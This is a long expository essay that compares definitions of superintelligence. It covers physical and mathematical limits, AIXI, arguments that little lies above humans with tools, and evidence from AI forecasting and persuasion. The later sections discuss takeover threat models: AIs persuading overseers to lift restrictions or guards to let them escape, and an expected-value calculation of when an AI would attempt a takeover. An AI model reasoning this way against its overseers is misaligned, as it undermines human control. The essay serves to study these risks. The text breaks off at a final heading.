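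A superintelligence would add the ability to work out the programs. Constructor theory's account of possible tasks does not measure how hard it is to find a program or how many experiments the search would take. Deutsch believes that people can in principle acquire all such knowledge, so he denies that any mind could be beyond ours in kind.

### Three meanings of "could"

People who argue over what a superintelligence could do often mean different things by "could". Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which the technology writer Ramez Naam endorsed the remark that no tokens (the units of text that language models produce), however good, can turn lead into gold. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that this is entirely feasible. He expects that extremely capable AI systems could quickly build the infrastructure for it, after a period of research and construction. Mowshowitz adds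 that people did turn lead into gold in 2025, though at a prohibitive cost.

In the broadest sense, "could" covers anything that some process could do. Lead can become gold in this sense, as the 2025 result proves. A narrower sense covers what an ideal mind could do with given resources. With a particle accelerator and a year, the best possible planner could make some definite amount of gold, probably a tiny one, but it could make none with a laptop and an afternoon. The narrowest sense covers what a particular system can do now. A model that only produces text makes no gold unless someone or something acts on the text.

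A little notation keeps these meanings apart. Let *P* be the set of tasks that physics permits. Let *I* be the set that an ideal mind could complete with certain starting knowledge, resources and time, and let *S* be the set that a particular system could complete under the same conditions. Then

*S* ⊆ *I* ⊆ *P*.

If a system completes a task, the task belongs to all three sets, but belonging to the sets doesn't imply that a system completes the task. Naam's remark is about *S* for a system that only writes. Greenblatt's reply starts with *P*, then adds research and construction that give the AI enough resources to bring the task into *I*. The two claims don't conflict as stated, but they would if Naam also meant that better thinking would not make the research and construction much faster.

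The best-known argument from *P* is that human brains exist, so physics permits human-level intelligence. AI Impacts (2022) shows that this establishes little about the resources required. No single person can do every job as well as the best person for that job. If one brain can hold only enough information for one career, a machine that could do any career would have to store much more than a brain does. Brains would then show that one brain's resources are enough for each skill, but not that they are enough for all skills together.

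The middle meaning gives the most defensible version of the limit definition. A superintelligence would be a system for which *S* equals *I*, meaning that it can do everything the best possible mind could do in its position. Even a system on a sealed computer could qualify, because an ideal mind could do no more there. This version separates intelligence from power, but it requires a definition of the best possible mind.

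### The mathematical limit

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the researchers behind Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, proposed such a definition in 2007. They measure an agent, written π, by how much reward it can expect across every environment that a computer program could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

An environment is a world together with a goal. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so simpler environments count more. The weighted sum of expected rewards over all environments, Υ(π), is the agent's Legg-Hutter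 score.

Suppose that only two environments existed, a guessing game with a 5-bit program and a maze with an 8-bit program. Their weights would be 1/32 and 1/256. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the game and 0.2 in the maze, while agent B expects 0.8 and 1.0:

A: 0.9/32 + 0.2/256 ≈ 0.0289

B: 0.8/32 + 1.0/256 ≈ 0.0289

The agents tie exactly. B is far better in the maze, but A's small lead in the guessing game counts eight times as much.

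Interesting tasks have much longer programs. If simulating chess takes 1,000 bits, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so becoming the world's best chess player would hardly change an agent's score. Two systems could have almost the same score and very different practical abilities, which is one reason not to read the score as a measure of risk. Genewein and colleagues say they use it only as formal backing for their continuum of intelligence, not literally.

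The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure *K*. A translator of fixed length can convert programs between any two general-purpose languages, so for very complex environments the choice changes *K* by only a small fraction. But a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the measure to tasks of human interest. But a strict restriction would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees, and someone would have to choose the tasks.

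Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its world and assigns simpler hypotheses higher initial probabilities. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it investigates whenever it expects the information to increase its later reward.

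No computer, however fast, can run AIXI exactly. Updating its probabilities requires determining what every possible program outputs. Some programs run forever without producing any more output, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them.

AIXI therefore fails the "nothing more" clause. This assumes that a computer could in principle simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. If someone built AIXI, a computer could then simulate it, but no computer can run AIXI. Genewein and colleagues describe the assumption as widely accepted but disputed by some. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, has suggested that understanding consciousness may require physics that computers can't simulate.

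AIXI doesn't meet the "everything" half of the definition either. It has the highest average reward across all environments, weighted by simplicity, but not the highest reward in each one. For example, an environment might have two unmarked doors, one of which locks behind whoever enters and gives no further reward. AIXI would have to choose before it had a chance to learn which door is which, and in some versions of this environment it would choose wrongly. A much less intelligent agent that already knew which door was the trap would do better.

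AIXI is also a poor model of a mind inside the physical world. It uses only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so it can't represent itself as part of its environment. For example, it can't account for the possibility that someone might switch off its computer, or for the electricity its thinking uses. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this problem and allows for several such agents in the same world. For any real system, though, the resources used in thinking matter as much as the quality of the conclusions.

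AIXI remains useful as an upper bound because no system that anyone could build would have a higher Legg-Hutter score. Some algorithms approximate it and provably improve with more computing power, although the simplest need rapidly growing amounts for steady gains in intelligence. A given amount of matter and energy presumably allows some maximum score below AIXI's. That maximum, which nobody knows, would be the mathematical counterpart of the physical limit.

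### What a fixed limit is good for

One advantage of a limit definition over human-relative ones is that its standard doesn't change. Google DeepMind's threshold needs a fixed date, 2010, but the laws of physics stay the same, even if people come to understand them better. With a limit definition, there is also no need to decide whether to compare a machine with the median person, the best expert or 30,000 experts.

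The definition also helps prevent two opposite mistakes. One is to picture a superintelligence as just a clever person, when physics permits minds that copy themselves and think thousands of times faster than humans do. The other is to picture it as all-powerful. Under this definition, anyone who claims that a superintelligence could do something has to explain why physics permits it, and those who disagree have to say whether the obstacle is a law of physics or only cost and time.

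Engineers can also use physical limits for worst-case planning. One such limit is that a signal from Mars takes at least three minutes to reach Earth, no matter who sends it. If a safeguard would hold against an opponent that could do anything physics allows, it would hold against every AI, so engineers wouldn't need to forecast AI progress. But very few safeguards would pass this test, because physics also allows an opponent to bribe the people who run them.

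### Bounded but not small

According to Mowshowitz, critics sometimes wrongly infer from the existence of limits that superintelligence would be a roughly normal technology. When someone claims that it would outclass people, they answer that it would not be omnipotent. Adi, a critic arguing with Mowshowitz, agreed that this is a mistake but thought that people also make the reverse one, by defending a modest claim about very capable AI and then reasoning as if the AI could do almost anything.

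Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an encyclopaedia entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others last updated in 2016, replies to the critics that "bounded" does not imply "small". A supernova is not infinitely hot, but an ordinary flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone who walked into one.

The reply is correct, but the existence of a limit doesn't show that the limit is high either. For some tasks it is at the human level. Arbital gives the example of noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence can't beat a careful person because the person already plays perfectly. We need evidence about tasks such as inventing drugs or persuading voters to know how far their limits are above human performance, if at all.

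Arbital's own definition allows for such ceilings. It requires a superintelligence to be better than all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, except where its performance is already optimal. Without this exception, no machine could qualify, because even perfect play at noughts and crosses is no better than the best human play.

The entry also describes what people should expect from such a system even though it is neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. It may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains. But a person should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low, since the system would already have taken into account whatever the person knows. The same holds for plans. Suppose that a system has utility function *U*, a numerical measure of how much it values each outcome, and that someone predicts it will follow plan π₀. If people can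 see another plan π₁ for which

E[*U* | π₀] < E[*U* | π₁],

they should expect the system not to follow π₀, because π₁ would give it more of what it values. It may not choose π₁ either, since it might know of something better still. This gives people a way to detect that a system falls short. If they repeatedly find better plans for its goals than the ones it follows, it isn't superintelligent in Arbital's sense. Failing to find any doesn't prove that it is.

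### Problems with defining superintelligence by the limit

No finite system can do everything that is physically possible. For any computer with a fixed amount of memory, a larger computer that can sort a longer list is physically possible. Advocates can answer by requiring only near-maturity, or the best possible use of given resources. But then they have to specify how near, or which resources, and the definition loses much of its simplicity.

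A deeper problem is testing whether a system meets the definition. If a system looks for a cure for a disease and fails, there may be no cure, the cure may be impossible to find with the system's laboratory, or a better mind might have found it in the same laboratory. Only in the last case has the system fallen short of an ideal mind. Even if the system succeeds, an ideal mind might have found the cure in a tenth of the time. Anyone can confirm that a machine plays noughts and crosses perfectly by working out the best move in every position, but nobody knows the best possible results in medicine, engineering or politics.

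Genewein and colleagues list several kinds of limits on an artificial superintelligence (ASI), including the speed of light, the time experiments take, imperfect measurements and problems that no algorithm can solve. They acknowledge that these limits do not easily settle whether an ASI could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. If an ASI can by definition do everything possible, then "an ASI could cure ageing" just means that a cure for ageing is possible. Whether such a cure is possible is a question about biology, and the definition provides no evidence on it.

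Physics is hardly relevant to some questions. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Adrien Ecoffet, who asked whether a "superpersuasive" AI could get a high-speed railway between San Francisco and Los Angeles built in under ten years for less than $50 billion, with existing construction technology. Dean Ball said no. Mowshowitz thinks a sufficiently persuasive AI could, but would take over at least the government of California in the process. The disagreement is about how far persuasion can change what politicians and officials do, not about whether physics allows the railway.

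The most serious objection for risk assessment is that the definition gives an endpoint rather than a threshold. People who want to stay in control of AI need to know what level of ability would be enough to take control from them, and that level may be far below the endpoint. Arbital argues that most problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) should appear before full superintelligence, so researchers should identify the particular ability that causes each problem.

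The argument in *If Anyone Builds It* also requires far less capability than the physical limit. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strong superiority in one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage, and they too cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. The objection about disease and local allies applies here too. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, systems that no limit definition would count as superintelligent would endanger the world.

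Mowshowitz says he has mostly stopped arguing from exotic possibilities such as self-replicating diamond nanomachines. He thinks they are rather likely, but they are harder to justify, and critics use them to dismiss the rest of his case. In his analogy, James Bond might have an improbable gadget but certainly has a gun, which is all he needs. In his view, AI could be dangerous with abilities that people already have, given enough computing power and data. That claim is easier to investigate than one about the limits of physics, because researchers can study what people have achieved with those abilities and what stopped them.

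## The view that little lies above people with tools

Several scientists accept that physics limits what any mind can do but doubt that this limit leaves room for a kind of mind much higher than ours. They compare machines with people who have computers, libraries and institutions, and they think such people can in principle achieve whatever any mind could. If they are right, a machine could easily outperform a person working alone and still have little advantage over people with good tools.

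### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch makes the most ambitious case in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. His first premise, which he later built into constructor theory, is that people can bring about anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge. The second is that this knowledge consists of explanations, which people create by guessing and criticising their guesses. The third is that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything any mind could explain. It follows that no mind could have knowledge that people could never acquire. A machine could think faster or remember more, but Deutsch regards these as differences of degree, which people can make up for with computers.

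The argument resembles a result about computers. Given enough time and memory, an old laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can. Deutsch thinks that minds have a similar threshold, that people are already above it, and that there is no higher one. He can reject Bostrom's comparison with gorillas because, on this view, gorillas are below the threshold.

However, the result about computers does not establish the third premise. With enough paper, a person could carry out by hand the program of a machine that understands some deep theory. The person would get the machine's answers without necessarily understanding them, as a clerk can calculate a tax bill without knowing the reasons for the rules. Deutsch needs the further claim that people could come to understand the theory. He argues that declaring part of the world permanently beyond explanation is no better than appealing to the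 supernatural. This is a good reason not to assume that human understanding has a limit, but it doesn't prove that it has none. The success of science is some evidence for his view, since brains that evolved for hunting and gathering turned out to be capable of quantum theory, but a list of successes can't include theories that people are unable to think of.

### A day and ten thousand years

Even if people are universal explainers, this says nothing about speed, cost or error. Suppose that a proof has 20 million steps. A mathematician who completes one step an hour and works 2,000 hours a year would need

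20,000,000 / 2,000 = 10,000 years.

A machine that completes about 230 steps a second would finish in a day. Both can produce the proof, so neither mind is of a higher kind by Deutsch's standard. But after a forty-year career, the mathematician would have finished 0.4% of it. Successors could continue the proof if each could learn the earlier work and still have time to add to it. Hiring thousands of mathematicians would help only if they could work on different steps at once.

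Errors make the difference larger. If the mathematician and the machine each make one mistake per million steps, each can expect 20 mistakes in the proof, and the chance of making none is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. A check that overlooks one mistake in a million would reduce the expected number of mistakes to 0.00002. People can therefore make the proof as reliable as they like, as Deutsch's argument requires. But if checking takes as long as proving, the machine needs one more day and the mathematician another 10,000 years.

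Deutsch answers that the mathematician may use the machine. That helps anyone who controls the machine and wants the proof, but not the machine's opponents. They may run out of time, as in the exchange between Davis and MIRI, even if the machine is no different from them in kind. Bostrom's idea of minds that think thoughts people cannot think in practice still holds, because a delay of ten thousand years puts a thought out of practical reach.

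### Intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued against Good's intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In his view, intelligence belongs to a brain together with its body, surroundings and culture. A modern engineer can do more than an engineer of 1800 almost entirely because of better mathematics, software and colleagues, rather than a better brain. Chollet concludes that self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation as a whole. He thinks the rate of progress stays roughly steady, even though the number of scientists has grown enormously, because each advance makes the next one harder. A smarter brain in the same civilisation would soon meet the same obstacles.

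This is a strong objection to the idea that one machine could rapidly improve itself in isolation, but a weaker one to very capable AI, because machines can use most of the same culture. Language models learn from much of what people have written, and they can run the engineer's software. If copies of a model also replaced the colleagues, the civilisation that improves itself might consist mostly of machines. Whether it would still progress at a steady rate depends on why progress has been steady. If good ideas are getting harder to find, millions of extra researchers could make up for that for a while, but they would help much less if the main obstacle is waiting for experiments.

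### Amodei and the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a more moderate view, which he borrows from economics. A second worker on a large farm may add a lot to the harvest, but the hundredth adds little because the farm is by then short of land. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence would add if everything else a task needs stayed the same. For a new drug, the other things include data, laboratory time and approval from regulators.

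He expects powerful AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In biology, he thinks it could achieve in five to ten years what would otherwise take people 50 to 100. Progress would speed up roughly tenfold while the amount of thinking increased by far more than that, so the returns to more thinking diminish steeply but remain large. Fortune (2026) reported on a later essay in which he warned that such a country might pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century.

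Amodei is more doubtful about how much intelligence beyond genius level would add. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he said that chess and Go have a very high ceiling for intelligence but that the real world imposes many limits. He questioned whether a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter saw no argument for expecting AI progress to stop at the level of the best people. Another pointed to a footnote in which Amodei expects AI to help create better AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because of the same diminishing returns.

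In April 2026, one critic concluded that Amodei probably doesn't believe in superintelligence. The critic defined that belief roughly as thinking that people can build minds well above the human level and that the extra intelligence would greatly increase their power to steer the world. Others replied that a country of geniuses is obviously a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition and that Amodei just expects it to have less impact than the critic does. Such a country would also pass Google DeepMind's threshold for thinking. If genius-years simply add up, a million copies at ten times human speed would do 10 million genius-years of work per year, more than 30 times the required 300,000 expert-years.

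The critic answered that the word was supposed to stand for a set of beliefs, not for the country of geniuses. One of those beliefs was that a vastly smarter mind could develop advanced nanotechnology in much less than a couple of decades. The dispute was therefore partly about what the word meant, but the two sides also disagree about the facts. Another commenter split the factual disagreement into three questions, which were how intelligent machines can become, how strongly the world resists change, and whether a powerful AI would choose to hold back.

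The last of these matters most for takeover. Amodei describes an AI that obeys the law and waits for people to accept change. In the same interview, he said an AI that didn't have to care about people might go to Mars and build its own factories and society. His estimate of how fast AI could cure diseases assumes the AI follows the rules, so it is a poor guide to how fast a hostile AI could gain power.

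### "Normal technology" and the limits of skill

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They think risk depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and technology let them alter the climate. In that sense, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

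Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving. They divide the path to disaster into two steps, in which increasingly capable systems gain power and then escape human control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that powerful systems have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from gaining that power, through measures such as audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. They admit that this is much easier if AI can't greatly outperform people using AI, especially at persuasion. A highly persuasive system might talk its overseers into removing the restrictions.

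Narayanan and Kapoor predict that few real-world tasks are like chess, which is a counterexample to this view because a grandmaster working with a chess engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves. In many other tasks, they think, chance causes unavoidable errors and human performance is already close to the best possible. For example, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest or at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the forecasters work in teams and have simple tools.

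A little arithmetic shows how people could be close to a limit in forecasting. The Brier score measures the squared difference between a forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Suppose an event has a 70% probability. A perfect forecaster says 70% and still expects an error score of 0.21, which better judgement can't reduce. Someone who says 60% expects 0.22, so perfect judgement would improve their score by only 0.01.

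But better information can reduce the unavoidable error. Suppose a forecaster who reads the local newspapers can divide these events into two equal groups, one with a probability of 95% and the other with 45%. The average is still 70%, but the unavoidable error falls to (0.0475 + 0.2475)/2, or about 0.15. So trained people may be near the limit of accuracy for what they have time to read, but far from the limit for everything available. The second limit is the relevant one for a machine that reads thousands of pages an hour.

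### An AI wins a forecasting tournament

AI forecasting has improved quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, still led in October 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives their Brier score as 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027.

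In July, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI systems had matched superforecasters on the institute's own questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

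The result refutes the view, still reasonable a year earlier, that AI can't compete with skilled forecasters. It is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not outperform trained people by a meaningful margin, because the cup doesn't necessarily attract the world's best human forecasters and its questions cover about four months, not years. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

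Leading AI forecasters might owe their accuracy to repeating the judgement of human bettors. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it could see. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, because it sells the forecasts of superforecasters, but the concern is reasonable. However, one AI developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which nobody could do just by copying its prices. This could be luck, since the most successful of many bettors would look impressive even if none of them had any skill.

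Narayanan and Kapoor's view also roughly predicts a tie with the best people, because machines would improve until they reached the limit and then stop. If the machines kept improving past that point, it would count against their view. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts Metaculus's professionals about 0.13 Brier points ahead of a simple baseline. If that baseline answers 50% to every question, it scores 0.25 and the professionals score about 0.12. A perfect score is 0, so no forecaster could then beat the professionals by more than about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that is unavoidable error.

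If most forecasting error is unavoidable, forecasting is a poor test of how far machines could surpass people in general. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. A machine that can't beat people at Candy Land may still be far better than they are at chess, mathematics and programming.

A limit on how accurate forecasts can be doesn't limit how cheap or numerous they can be. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At $5 each, a buyer could get 2,000 AI forecasts for the price of one human forecast. Someone choosing among hundreds of plans could forecast the result of every one. But this requires conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock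 market crash. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still think AI is worse at these than the top superforecasters.

### Persuading strangers by text

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

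The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned after practicing for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

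| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone. Measured the same way, the AI led the same debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. The coaching may have helped, but the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

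Hackenburg and colleagues then restricted the AI to writing messages of human length at human speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. Under the restriction, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more, but it suggests that the AI won by supplying more material rather than arguing better per word.

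This supports Deutsch's view that machines differ from people in speed and not in kind, but that is little comfort to the people who lose, since the difference in speed was enough to beat world champions. The result also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim that people are essentially at the limit in persuasion, at least for text conversations between strangers. They could still reply, based on *AI as Normal Technology*, that a canvasser with an AI could do as well as the AI. That is probably true, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent it. But a canvasser who only passes on the AI's messages adds nothing to them, just as a grandmaster adds nothing by playing a chess engine's moves.

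Narayanan and Kapoor's specific prediction, about acts against self-interest, has not been refuted. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised average donations by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up £20 for charity, because people often donate voluntarily. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is even weaker evidence of whether an AI could persuade a guard to let it escape.

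The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. An AI that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, but a short-lived effect could be enough for a single decision, such as a vote or a bank transfer.

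*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that events have falsified their predictions about forecasting and persuasion or soon will. The dispute over persuasion depends on what "against their own self-interest" covers. Victims of fraud act against their interests but usually believe they are making a good investment or helping a relative. If such cases count, an AI could refute the prediction just by making false claims convincing, and participants in the experiments were already poor at telling false claims from true ones. If the prediction covers only people who know they are harming themselves, it may well hold, but then it excludes most of the ways a dishonest AI would be likely to manipulate people.

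## Definitions by the power to take over

Some AI safety researchers want to know whether an AI could take control from humanity, so they prefer a definition based on that ability, whatever level of intelligence it requires. Their definition doesn't depend on how far machines could surpass people who use tools, a question that is unlikely to be settled soon.

An AI's ability to take over depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI, much as a burglar's ability to enter a house depends on the lock. Let *A*(*t*) be the strength that AI systems could bring to a contest for control at time *t*, and let *D*(*t*) be the strength of everything that would resist them. A takeover is possible when

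*A*(*t*) > *D*(*t*).

No single number measures either side in a real contest, but the inequality shows why the same AI might qualify in one world and not in another. A model that could not take over today might be able to once an army put it in charge of its drones, and one that could break into most of today's computer networks might fail against networks that other AIs had spent two years repairing. Human-relative definitions and limit definitions describe only *A*, but Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage depends on both sides because it is a lead over rivals.

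### The argument over "overwhelming"

Several of the terms for such systems come from a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. It began with a post whose author had noticed people using "superintelligence" for AIs that were very good at some coding tasks but still generalised poorly and lost focus. The author didn't want to fight over the word, and argued that anyone with a specific concept to protect should give it a name too clumsy for casual conversation. The author chose "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI that is overwhelmingly superhuman compared with humanity as a whole.

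The author feared that such an AI could outthink humanity strategically, and that any small mismatch between its goals and people's would lead to extreme results. The author expected that everyone would probably die unless its builders gave it almost exactly the right goals. The author also worried that large numbers of moderately superintelligent AIs, each carefully controlled and harmless alone, might gradually gain power by being useful.

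Some readers objected to giving up the word "superintelligence". One asked whether a calculator counts as a superintelligence if beating most people at a few tasks is enough. Another thought "super" should suggest a different category, as it does in "Superman", but accepted that marketing was weakening its meaning.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected to using "overwhelming" for a degree of intelligence. He argued that an AI could overwhelm humanity without being qualitatively smarter, and that whether it succeeds depends partly on the countermeasures in place. The word therefore describes a relation between an AI and the world. He suggested "overwhelming, superintelligent AI" for a system with both properties, but added that people usually don't need to talk about that combination. If they mean AIs that pose a substantial risk of takeover, he thought they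 should leave out "superintelligence", because such AIs may not be superintelligent.

Shlegeris uses his own term, "galaxy-brained superintelligence", for an AI so intelligent that people can't be confident about what it could do, even if it had few resources and many constraints. He thinks controlling an AI becomes basically hopeless at some level of capability, and the term marks that level.

The post's author first replied that it was an advantage for "overwhelming" to depend on the world, because this reminds people that they could avoid the danger either by not building AIs above a certain power or by making civilisation more robust. The author then half withdrew this reply and admitted meaning roughly what Shlegeris meant by "galaxy-brained". To keep up with an overwhelming superintelligence, humanity would have to change by orders of magnitude, perhaps by augmenting human intelligence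 or by having trusted AIs oversee the whole world's security.

Shlegeris was right about the meaning of the word, but the author explains in the first reply why the relation is still worth naming. A government can't make an AI less intelligent after a rival has built it, but it can protect its own power stations. Someone who thinks only about the AI's intelligence may overlook that option.

They also discussed AIs that could build something worse. The opening post mentioned these in a parenthesis, which Shlegeris thought was a mistake. He expects that moderately superintelligent AIs could build galaxy-brained ones within months to years if they were given the resources or stole them, but he doubts they could do it with very few resources. People might therefore stay safe from the weaker AIs by controlling those AIs' access to computers, but this would come too late against a galaxy-brained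 AI. The post's author agreed with the distinction.

### Takeover, independence and transformation

Another participant proposed "takeover-capable AI", which names the worry directly without suggesting that an AI must belong to a higher category of intelligence. The participant noted that individual people have taken over much of the world several times while being smarter than those around them only in limited ways. They did so mostly by convincing one group after another that obeying was in its interest. The comparison helps show that conquest doesn't require genius. But these conquerors already belonged to human societies and had families, armies and legal titles, for which an AI would have to find substitutes.

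The term doesn't specify which AIs to count. A company may run a million copies of one model, which may or may not work together. One reader suggested comparing the combined intelligence of all the AIs that can work together to that of the people who manage to work together against them. This is better than comparing one copy to one person, or one company's AI to all of humanity. If people can't agree on a response, they will resist much less effectively than eight billion people could together.

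Another suggestion was "independence-gaining" AI, meaning an AI that could obtain energy, computers and whatever else it needs without further help from people. The LessWrong user jrincayc, who uses the same phrase, would accept limiting everyone to computers with about 512 kibibytes of memory, roughly those of the mid-1980s, to prevent accidents. Few people think that so little hardware could be dangerous, and no demonstration supports jrincayc's estimate.

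The concept is still useful, because independence depends heavily on the resources available to the AI. An AI connected to today's internet might do paid work online and order circuit boards by post. With the technology of the 1800s, it might have to mine coal and build a steam engine to drive a mechanical computer. On the Moon, it would have to make solar panels and chips from the crust. An AI that already ran a factory could probably gain independence with less intelligence than an AI in any of these situations.

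"Transformative AI" is broader than the other terms. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, used it for AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An AI could do this by curing diseases and replacing most office workers while people stayed in charge, so the term is a poor substitute for "takeover-capable". However, Shlegeris says galaxy-brained superintelligence was a core part of Open Philanthropy's concern.

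| Term | What a system must be or do | What else the threshold depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming superintelligence | Be far beyond humanity as a whole | Humanity's defences, if "overwhelming" has its usual meaning |
| Galaxy-brained superintelligence | Be so intelligent that controlling it is basically hopeless | Little, since it would be dangerous even with few resources |
| Takeover-capable AI | Be able to take control from humanity | Defences, and how well each side coordinates |
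| Independence-gaining AI | Be able to secure its own energy and hardware | The tools and industry within its reach |
| Transformative AI | Change society as much as an industrial revolution | How widely people use it |

### How much capability a takeover needs

None of the first four thresholds requires an AI to come near the limits of physics. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the usual argument for existential risk before listing its weak points. That argument concerns systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Shlegeris sees substantial risk from AIs that are "not wildly superintelligent". In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he adds that people might hand control to such AIs, intentionally or not.

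Shlegeris thinks that a takeover by a wildly superintelligent AI would probably kill fewer people than a takeover by an AI barely capable of one. The barely capable AI might have to kill people to get their resources even if it would rather not, while a far stronger one could take what it wanted and leave them alive.

However, lowering the threshold weakens another part of the argument. Shlegeris finds the case that AIs will learn badly wrong goals and conspire against people much stronger for galaxy-brained AIs than for barely superhuman ones. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* raises a related problem, that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on AIs that could take over very easily and in many different ways. For such an AI, trying costs almost nothing. A weaker AI has to consider what happens if it fails. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, continued cooperation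 at 0.6 and a failed attempt, after which people shut it down, at 0. With a probability *p* of success, it gains from trying only if

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 > 0.6,

so it needs better than a 60% chance. Some AIs able to take over would therefore decide not to try, and people could make more of them decide this way by treating cooperative AIs well.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

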